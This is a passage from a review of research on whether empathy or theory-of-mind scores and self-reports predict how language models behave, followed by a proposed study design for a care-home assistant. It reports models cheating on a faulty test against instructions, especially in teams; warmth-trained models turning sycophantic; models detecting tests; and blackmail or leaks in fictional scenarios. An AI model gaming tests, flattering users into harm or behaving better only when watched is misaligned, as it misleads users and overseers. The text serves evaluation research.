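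None of these tasks involves helping anyone. The study also tests something narrower than its title suggests. For each model, Han and colleagues varied the instructions that precede a conversation and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's wording is. They then checked whether the model behaved differently in runs where it described itself as more agreeable. That resembles asking whether Ben helps more on days when he feels kind. Someone choosing between two models wants to know whether the one with the higher score behaves better. Self-descriptions that stay steady across a model's runs could still predict this, even if they don't predict how its behavior varies from run to run.

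In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), largely the same team, asked whether the questionnaires were at fault. They note that even in people, broad traits rarely correlate above .20 with specific behaviour, whereas intentions to do a specific thing correlate at about .47 with doing it. They therefore replaced statements about general traits, such as being a cautious person, with statements about intentions for the task, such as flipping cards carefully in the game. They tested 11 models twice, once with the questions and the task in the same conversation and once in separate conversations. The last column of the table shows how well a model's behaviour in one setting matched its behaviour in the other.

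| Behaviour | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour across the two settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Stereotyped associations | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

The specific questions predicted conduct much better than the Big Five, whose best correlations with honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking were only .06 to .07 even in the same conversation. So using a single conversation isn't enough to make a broad questionnaire predictive. Empathy questionnaires are also broad and might have the same problem, but the study did not include one.

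Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a self-report might match behaviour. One is that the context primes the model. Suppose a model has just agreed that it should stick to its own answers. When a user then disagrees with it, the earlier exchange is still in the model's context and works like an instruction. A new conversation doesn't include that exchange. Priming seems to explain the result for sycophancy, where the correlation vanished and the behaviour itself changed.

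The other reason is that training has shaped both what the model reports and what it does. In that case, the link should persist in a new conversation, as it mostly did for honesty. It also persisted for stereotypes, but in the opposite direction. When models reported a stronger intention to avoid bias, their associations were more stereotyped. The researchers count this as consistent with theory, because people who try to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. Still, anyone who took the self-report at face value would wrongly expect the associations to be less stereotyped.

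Averages over the 11 models also hide large differences between them. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation between questionnaire scores and behaviour across separate conversations. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the correlation was −.53 even within one conversation. A user would therefore have to test each model's behaviour to check the correlation, which would make the questionnaire unnecessary.

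### Questions written for models, and who rates the answers

Questionnaires may fail to predict a language model's conduct because psychologists wrote them for people. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this with 300 new items about what assistants do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing ambiguous requests. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. Factor analysis produced five scales with excellent internal consistency (alphas of at least .93). Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests. Three language models rated all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

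| Scale | Self-report and people's ratings | Self-report and machine ratings | People's and machine ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference (stays in scope, withholds judgment) | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness (refuses, is cautious) | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity (disclaimers, preambles, offers) | .40 | .20 | .53 |

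On average, the models' self-reports correlated at .09 with people's ratings (interval −.07 to .18). Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded. Unreliable ratings can't explain such a low correlation, because the ratings were consistent enough to allow correlations of .55 to .78, and people and machines mostly agreed about how the models behaved. With 25 models, the correlation for any single scale remains uncertain (for responsiveness, the interval runs from −.21 to .46).

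On Responsiveness, the closest of the five scales to warmth, a model whose self-report score is in the top half has about a 68% chance of being in the top half according to machine raters, but only a 56% chance according to people. Self-reports correlate .53 with machine ratings, which correlate .59 with people's ratings. If all three measured a single attribute, self-reports should therefore correlate at least .53 × .59, or about .31, with people's ratings, but the correlation is .18. One explanation is that the machine raters and the self-reports share a trained idea of how a good assistant sounds, which would be the shared-method problem that Campbell and Fiske described. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the difference between .53 and .18 just reaches significance (*p* = .04) and Contreras could not rule out a single attribute. Still, a developer who checked an empathy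 questionnaire only against another model's ratings could easily be too confident in it.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, measured models' values and personality traits without using raters. They took 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five prepared replies that earlier research had linked to particular values and traits. They calculated how likely each of eight open models was to produce each reply, ranked the model's values and traits accordingly, and compared these rankings with rankings from questionnaires. Two questionnaires on the same subject agreed well, at .74 for values and .77 for personality, but the questionnaire rankings agreed with the reply-based rankings at only .11 to .31.

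People's questionnaire answers predicted which of the prepared replies were closest to their own thinking, but this connection was much weaker in the models. Song and colleagues suggest that the models recognise what a questionnaire item is about and give the answer that their training favours. When the researchers rewrote items to make their subject less obvious, the models' answers became less consistent. An item about having tender feelings for the less fortunate has an especially obvious subject. The comparison has weaknesses, since a ranking of five personality traits is coarse, and a model choosing freely might write none of the prepared replies.

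### The missing comparison

Very little of this evidence concerns empathy, and none of it concerns performance on a mind-reading test:

| Study | What predicted the behaviour | What counted as behaviour | Empathy or theory of mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andric | Self-described altruism; word sorting | One of two choices for a friend | Neither |
| Taubenfeld and colleagues | Self-ratings based on several questionnaires | Advice to users | Empathy, as self-description |
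| Han and colleagues | Self-described personality | Risk-taking, bias, honesty, sycophancy | Neither |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | Stated intentions and attitudes; personality | The same four kinds of task | Neither |
| Contreras | Self-described habits as an assistant | Ratings of replies | Neither |
| Song and colleagues | Self-described values and personality | Likelihood of particular replies | Neither |

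No published study appears to have tested a range of models on a theory-of-mind benchmark and correlated their scores with prosocial behaviour. The claim that a high RMET or false-belief score makes a model more likely to treat people well is therefore untested, as is the claim that it makes a model more dangerous. Models' failures to describe themselves accurately don't settle whether the scores predict conduct, because in people, too, self-rated understanding is almost unrelated to skill, and skill is separately related to helping.

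### Telling a model to care

In some studies, empathy appears to predict helping in language models because the researchers wrote the level of empathy into the model's instructions. *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 104 simulated people, each created by giving the model a profile that included levels of empathic concern and altruism. The model then rated from 1 to 7 how willing it was to do things such as volunteer, donate and recycle. With GPT-4o, altruism influenced these ratings most, followed by empathic concern. The researchers found a similar pattern in 54 human participants.

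This result may be useful for simulating a population. It shows that GPT-4o can work out what an altruistic character would report, which is a form of social understanding. But it is close to circular as evidence that a trait predicts conduct, like questionnaires that predict helping because they contain items about helping. The outcome was also a stated intention rather than actual help.

Instructions can change choices as well as ratings. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), a model playing the dictator game gave away 49.1% of the money when its instructions described it as generous and 22.1% when they described it as selfish. Han and colleagues, however, found that an agreeable persona left sycophancy unchanged. The results may differ because telling a model to be generous comes close to telling it how to divide money, whereas a model has to infer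 what an agreeable character would do when a user disagrees about a moral dilemma. Kocielnik and colleagues found that character descriptions made self-reports more consistent across conversations but did not restore the link with behaviour in any model that had lost it.

### Prompting a model to think about minds

If understanding others makes a model kinder, prompting it to consider another player's mind should make it more generous. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment of this kind, with 2,700 ultimatum games between copies of six models. Each pair had up to five rounds to agree on how to divide $10. The researchers told each player to be greedy, fair or selfless. Before acting, players did no explicit reasoning, thought step by step, or reasoned about the beliefs, desires and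 intentions of themselves, the other player, or both.

The researchers report that theory-of-mind reasoning brought the models closer to human norms, but those norms depended on the assigned character. A fair proposer should keep half the money, a selfless one at most 30%, and a greedy one at least 70%. A greedy player who keeps $8 therefore gets a perfect score. If theory-of-mind reasoning had helped greedy players reach the 70% threshold, the researchers would have counted that as an improvement.

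It is doubtful that theory-of-mind reasoning improved the models' play. Compared with step-by-step thinking, all three kinds reduced proposers' average deviation from the norm by 0.12 to 0.16, but using no reasoning at all reduced it by 0.14. Reasoning about both minds did help responders to accept offers closer to their norm. Most of the effects of reasoning disappeared when Yadav and colleagues accounted for the dependence between games with the same set-up.

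The assigned character mattered far more. Proposers assigned a greedy character chose a greedy strategy for their opening offer in 896 of 899 games, and those assigned a selfless character chose a generous strategy in 740 of 899. The same models played both characters, with the same ability to reason about the other player. This fits the evidence from children, who used what they had learned about beliefs both to win stickers and to spare someone's feelings.

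Prompting a model to reason about a partner's mind may not change its actions much, even in tasks that don't involve kindness. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) tested 16 models that process both images and text in a task that required them to coordinate through nonverbal signals. Requiring a particular level of reasoning about the partner's mind did not reliably change what the models did. Most models failed to send clear signals, and their partners failed to act on the signals that were clear.

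### Training a model to sound warm

Developers can also train a model to be warmer, which lets us see what else changes. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took real conversations between people and language models and rewrote the models' replies to sound warmer. The new replies had more expressions of empathy and more validation of the user, but were meant to keep the same content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on these replies. People rated the retrained models as warmer than the originals.

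The warm models made more mistakes. On questions about medicine, trivia, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories, the chance of a wrong answer rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase depended on what else the user wrote:

| What the user added to the question | Extra wrong answers from the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
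| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Suppose Ana tells a language model that she is frightened for her mother and thinks two of her mother's medicines are safe to take together. If they are not, she needs the model to contradict her. A model trained to be warmer is more likely than the original to comfort her and agree. Anyone who judged the two replies by how caring they sounded would probably prefer the one that could harm her mother.

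Further training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on replies they had rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, with changes ranging from 13 points fewer errors to 3 points more. Standard tests would not have revealed the problem, because the warm models kept their scores in mathematics and, except for the smallest, in general knowledge, and they refused harmful requests about as often as before.

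This is the strongest causal evidence in this area, but it concerns only one way of making a model warm. The researchers trained the models to use validating language, among other features, and a model that has learned to validate feelings may easily go on to validate beliefs. A developer could presumably write training examples that are warm and also correct the user. The study also didn't compare models that already differed in warmth, so it doesn't show that the warmer of two existing models is less accurate.

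People's ratings of a chatbot's empathy can also partly reflect how much it agrees with them. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who rated a chatbot as more sycophantic also rated it as more empathic (*r* = .32) and more agreeable (*r* = .47). Empathy ratings were correlated with uncritical agreement (*r* = .34) and with how excited the chatbot seemed, but not with obsequiousness, or fawning. A developer who chooses the model that users find more empathic might therefore select partly for agreement with the user.

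### The same model in another situation

A test score can predict conduct only if the conduct is reasonably stable, and a language model's conduct can change sharply with the situation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave models programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Working alone, copies of one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time. When copies worked in teams and could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of them cheated.

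The models still differed. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time, so its conduct was stable at least in this setting. But a researcher who had tested the OpenAI model working alone would have given it a high score for following rules, and that score would have been a very poor guide to its conduct in a team.

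## Designing a study that could show a language model is prosocial

The OpenAI model in Vaid's experiments followed the rules when it worked alone and cheated when it worked in a team. A study of whether a model is prosocial therefore has to begin by stating where, and toward whom, the model is supposed to behave well. The seven-step procedure below draws on other researchers' methods for defining what a benchmark measures, adjusting for general capability and checking whether a model recognises a test. The order of the steps, the definition of cost, the care-home tasks and the table of permitted sentences are new, untested proposals.

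### Wording the claim

The claim that a model is prosocial is too vague to test. A care home might instead claim that version 3 of its assistant, running with the home's own system prompt (the instructions given before every conversation), will warn staff about a risk to a resident even if the warning displeases the user or stops the assistant from finishing its task. This claim specifies the model, its instructions, the people who benefit and the goals that may conflict with helping them. Evidence for it might not apply to a new version or a different prompt.

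The claim has to say who benefits, because a model usually talks to one person and can please that person while harming someone else. Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues (2026), in *Theory Trace Card*, note that in 2023 the National Eating Disorder Association withdrew its helpline chatbot, Tessa, after the chatbot gave advice about weight loss and calorie deficits. They point out that common empathy benchmarks mostly score whether a model recognises an emotion or responds in a fitting tone. A chatbot could do both and still recommend a calorie deficit. They propose that each test come with a short document that defines the attribute being tested and states which parts of it the test covers and which conclusions the score can and cannot support.

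A simple way to test the claim's wording is to show two colleagues some hypothetical results. If they disagree about whether a result would refute the claim, the claim is still too vague.

### Mapping the construct

Benchmark designers often skip this step. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and narrowed them down to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts then reviewed these. They found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but that 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. (The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences, and reviewers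 who coded the same paper agreed only moderately.)

Bean and colleagues recommend that designers define the phenomenon, measure nothing else, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity. Error analysis is especially useful for a study of helping. A model that doesn't warn the staff may have missed the risk, noticed it and carried on working, or written a warning that the scoring program couldn't read. Only noticing the risk and carrying on is evidence that the model lacks a prosocial disposition.

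A definition of prosociality also needs a theory behind it. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) argues that researchers should define a model's human-like capabilities by their expected relations to other capabilities and tasks, as Cronbach and Meehl proposed for people. Freiesleben objects to Borsboom's causal account because it requires the attribute to exist inside the model and cause its scores. Researchers have so far found internal mechanisms mainly for narrow abilities and concepts, such as addition or the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge. Kane and Messick's approach avoids this problem, but Freiesleben thinks it gives too little help in working out what the attribute is.

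Freiesleben's procedure is to draw up the network, design benchmarks for the tasks in it, check whether the scores correlate as predicted, and revise the network or the benchmarks if they don't. For the care home's claim, the network might contain these predictions:

- A model that warns staff during a chat also tends to warn them while it is doing another job, such as preparing a rota.
- It helps less often as the cost rises, but still more often than other models do at the same cost.
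- It helps about as often when nobody would find out that it had noticed the problem.
- Its warnings have little to do with how warm it sounds or how readily it agrees with users.

If the model warns staff only when the user seems to want a warning, the study has probably measured compliance.

When benchmark scores contradict the network of expected relationships, Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first. That makes sense for reasoning, the paper's main example, because psychologists have a well-supported theory of how reasoning relates to other abilities. It is riskier for prosociality, since even in people one generous act only weakly predicts another. Researchers who always blame the benchmark could never discover that models have no general prosocial disposition, so they should decide in advance which results would convince them of that.

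### Choosing tasks with a real trade-off

The conduct tasks should look as little like the social test as possible. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks with a similar design sometimes agreed better than benchmarks for the same concept. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. Multiple-choice dilemmas are therefore a poor measure of conduct if the predictor is a multiple-choice test of mind-reading.

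In one possible task, a care home manager asks the model for a cheerful letter telling a family that their mother has settled in well, but the home's notes show that she has fallen twice this week. Being honest will displease the manager. In another, the model has 30 steps to complete a staff rota and finds partway through that a resident's nut allergy is missing from the kitchen's list. Telling the kitchen takes six steps, which leaves too few to finish the rota.

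It is hard to say what a model gives up in these choices, because it has no wages or free time. In *Outraged AI* (2025), models could give up as many as 9 of their 10 points to punish an unfair player. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) assigned each model a personal reward, and Gemini 2.5 Pro described one sacrifice as "a small hit to my personal reward". Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, studied how the number of turns available to a model affects whether it does favours for other models.

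Points that exist only in a prompt are like the imaginary dollars in some studies of people. Giving up turns is a more convincing sacrifice, because a model that runs out of them fails its task, but we don't know whether a model minds failing. A study can avoid that question by defining sacrifice as the loss of something the model otherwise reliably protects, such as a finished task or a user's approval.

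To check that the loss counts as a cost, researchers can add a version in which the allergy is already on the kitchen's list, so that a warning helps nobody. These invented results show how often two models warn the kitchen:

| Situation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Warning protects a resident; steps to spare | 95% | 95% |
| Warning protects a resident; no steps to spare | 70% | 70% |
| Warning helps nobody; steps to spare | 30% | 92% |
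| Warning helps nobody; no steps to spare | 5% | 68% |

Model A gives up its rota mainly when somebody needs it to. Model B sends warnings whether or not anybody needs them, so there is no evidence that it was protecting the rota. A study with only the first two situations would rate the models equally.

Poor scoring can reward a model like B. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time:

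F1 = 2 × 1 × .527 / (1 + .527) = .69

That beats five of the 21 real models, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A helping score should likewise give credit for not intervening when nobody needs help.

### Separating social skill from general capability

A more capable model may do better on both the social test and the conduct tasks simply because it follows long instructions better. But the two scores don't always rise together. Among the 15 models in *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), the best scored 4.41 for comprehension and 4.76 for tone, but none averaged above 3.08 for avoiding harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 lower on avoiding harm.

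One way to separate abilities is a latent-factor model, the kind of factor analysis that Higgins and colleagues applied to the RMET. It treats each benchmark score as a weighted sum of a few unobserved factors:

score = (loading 1 × factor 1) + (loading 2 × factor 2) + … + error

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, did this for 4,395 models and 19 sets of puzzles. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the sets had in common. Kearns considered this factor largely a stand-in for model size, because size explained 47% of the differences between models on it. The thesis therefore proposes a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences the factors and scores follow an S-shaped curve that levels off near the bottom and top of the scale. Under this approach, three factors replaced the large one and accounted for 41%, 36%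 and 14%.

The curve seems to explain most of this result. When Kearns used the curve without size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before. The new model predicted scores on puzzles it had not been fitted to somewhat better than a rival method, but the difference was not statistically significant. A different assumption about the shape of the scores can split a factor up, so researchers should be slow to treat a factor as a real ability. None of the 19 sets measured conduct.

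Conduct may not reduce to one factor either. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that three factors were needed to describe 134 models' results on eight safety benchmarks. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on a test of needless refusal (correlations of −.67 to −.77). A single prosociality score could hide a similar conflict, for example between protecting residents and respecting their wishes.

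With fewer models, a partial correlation is more practical. It estimates how closely two measures go together among models with the same level of a third. Suppose that social scores correlate at .35 with prosocial conduct, and that general capability correlates at .70 with social scores and .40 with conduct. Capability alone would produce a correlation of .70 × .40 = .28, so we subtract that and rescale the remainder:

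partial *r* = (.35 − .70 × .40) / √((1 − .70²) × (1 − .40²)) = .07 / .65 = .11

In this example, the model with the higher social score in a random pair would be the more prosocial one about 61% of the time, or 53% if the two were equally capable. A general capability test would predict conduct better than the social test, since it correlates with conduct at .40.

Even the .11 may be too high. If the capability test has a reliability of .80, random error has weakened both of its correlations, and the amount to subtract becomes .28 / .80 = .35, which leaves no link between social skill and conduct. The adjustment can also remove too much if the capability test includes questions about people's beliefs and intentions, because those questions measure part of the social skill that the researchers want to study. They should therefore report the correlation before and after adjustment, and repeat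 the analysis with a capability test that has no social content.

Wang and colleagues made this kind of adjustment with real models, using two knowledge tests to measure capability. Across 21 models, capability correlated at −.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, so more capable models tended to behave worse. When they expanded the group to 40 models, the correlation weakened to −.16. Capability may therefore have no fixed relation to good conduct, so each study has to measure that relation in its own set of models.

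### Counting the cases

The number of models needed depends on the size of the correlation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation *r* at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) / *z*)² + 3, where *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

By this calculation, detecting a correlation of .30 would take 85 independent models, and detecting one of .20 would take 194. Detecting the .11 that remained after adjustment would take about 650. The studies by Andric, Contreras and Taubenfeld and colleagues used 24 or 25 models, enough to detect only correlations of roughly .54 or more with the same reliability.

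Small samples can also suggest relations that don't exist. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −.64 between two safety benchmarks across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was .02 across 18 models. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least .50 in either direction.

Models from one family are not independent, because they share training data and methods. Suppose a study has 60 models in 12 families of five. If two models in the same family correlate at .70 on social scores and at .70 on conduct, the effective number of models is roughly

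60 / (1 + 4 × .70 × .70) = 20

Language models' names may not show which ones are related. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes PhyloLM, a method that estimates how closely models are related by comparing how they continue the same prompts, much as geneticists compare genes.

Testing each model in many languages or with many prompts doesn't solve the problem. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages, and scores for general knowledge and cultural sensitivity correlated at .84 across the 100 model-language combinations. Removing the averages for each model and each language reduced the correlation to .23.

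Desai and colleagues accounted for dependence among related models by resampling whole model families when they calculated confidence intervals. A quicker check is to repeat the analysis, leaving out one developer at a time. When Wang and colleagues did this, their estimate of .02 ranged from −.22 to .39, so they could not determine even the direction of the relation.

A researcher who can't find enough independent models can vary one model instead. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* gave a model prompts that differed only in whether they described the decision-maker as generous or selfish. The researchers then identified the 2,048 internal features most strongly associated with the difference, 0.024% of the total, and tested whether such features influenced the model's choices. Size and developer can't explain the result because everything else about the model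 stays the same, but prompts that describe the decision-maker this way may dictate the choice.

Training is a better way to test whether social skill itself matters. Researchers could train 20 copies of a model on stories about false beliefs and 20 on equally difficult stories about physical events, a comparison psychologists have used with children. They would then give all 40 copies the care-home tasks. Each separately trained copy would count as one case, however many prompts it answers. With 20 copies in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations.

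| Design | What counts as a case | Question it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare many models | A model, after allowing for related models | Do models with higher social scores behave better? | Too few independent families |
| Change one model's instructions | A set of instructions | How far can instructions change this model's conduct? | The instructions may dictate the choice |
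| Train copies of one model differently | A training run | Does teaching social skill change this model's conduct? | The result may not hold for other models |

The care home is choosing between existing models, so it needs the first design or direct tests of how each model behaves. A developer who wants to know whether social training makes a model kinder needs the third design.

### Using new situations and hiding the test

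Researchers should hold back some test situations until they have fixed their analysis. People who haven't seen the first set should write these, varying who needs help, what kind of help they need, and whether the model works alone or in a team. If a model warns the kitchen about an unlisted allergy but tells nobody about a broken stair rail, the first result doesn't support a claim that it warns people about risks in general.

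A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts as tests or real use. Given one random transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company, so the problem is likely to grow.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from tests or real conversations. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. To make tests harder to recognize, they take real conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write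 the next reply. They use the replies to predict how often the new model will misbehave, then check the predictions after its release.

Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour correlated at .91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates the method's accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would not change, and its largest error was a factor of 21. It did better than this assumption for most kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed substantially. Outside researchers can use public conversations, but predictions from these were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from OpenAI's own recent data.

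A study of prosocial conduct could use the same method with conversations in which the user's wishes conflict with someone else's interests. Raters who don't know which model wrote a reply would judge whether it protects the other person. The method works less well for tasks like the rota, because researchers would have to simulate the files and other systems that the model's actions change.

Researchers can also check whether a model mentions being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model does so in safety tests and in ordinary use. But a model may recognise a test without saying so. In all six models that *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined, internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary ones. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also cites evidence that what models learn about tests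 in training may make them behave more safely even when they don't mention being tested.

A more direct check is to write two versions of each task, one with obvious signs of a test and one without, in which the need for help is equally easy to notice. If a model warns the kitchen 90% of the time in the obvious version and 60% of the time in the natural one, the care home should rely on the 60% figure, though even that may be too high.

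### Matching the conclusion to the evidence

Wang and colleagues list each result beside the number of models, the uncertainty and the conclusion it supports. The proposed table below does the same for claims about prosociality. Its results are invented, except for the RMET score.

| Evidence | Permitted sentence | Unpermitted sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o scores 89% on the RMET | "GPT-4o chooses the expected word more often than most people do." | "GPT-4o is empathetic." |
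| A model scores high on an empathy questionnaire | "The model describes itself as caring." | "The model cares about people." |
| Social scores and conduct correlate at .35 across 100 independent models | "Models with higher social scores tended to help more on these tasks." | "Social skill makes models kinder." |
| The correlation falls to .11 after adjustment for capability, with an interval that includes zero | "We found no clear link beyond general capability." | "Social skill has nothing to do with conduct." |
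| Copies trained on false-belief stories help more than the comparison copies | "This training made this model help more on these tasks." | "Better theory of mind makes any model more helpful." |
| A model gives up its own task to protect residents in 70% of new, natural situations, and rarely does so when nobody benefits | "With this system prompt, this version usually protects residents in situations like these, even when it can't then finish its task." | "The model is good", or "The model will protect anyone, whatever the cost." |

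Only the evidence in the last row supports the care home's claim, and it doesn't come from a social test. Like Isaac's lift to the hospital, it doesn't show the motive. The home can rely on the result without knowing why the model warns the kitchen, but it should repeat the tasks whenever the developer changes the model or someone edits the system prompt.
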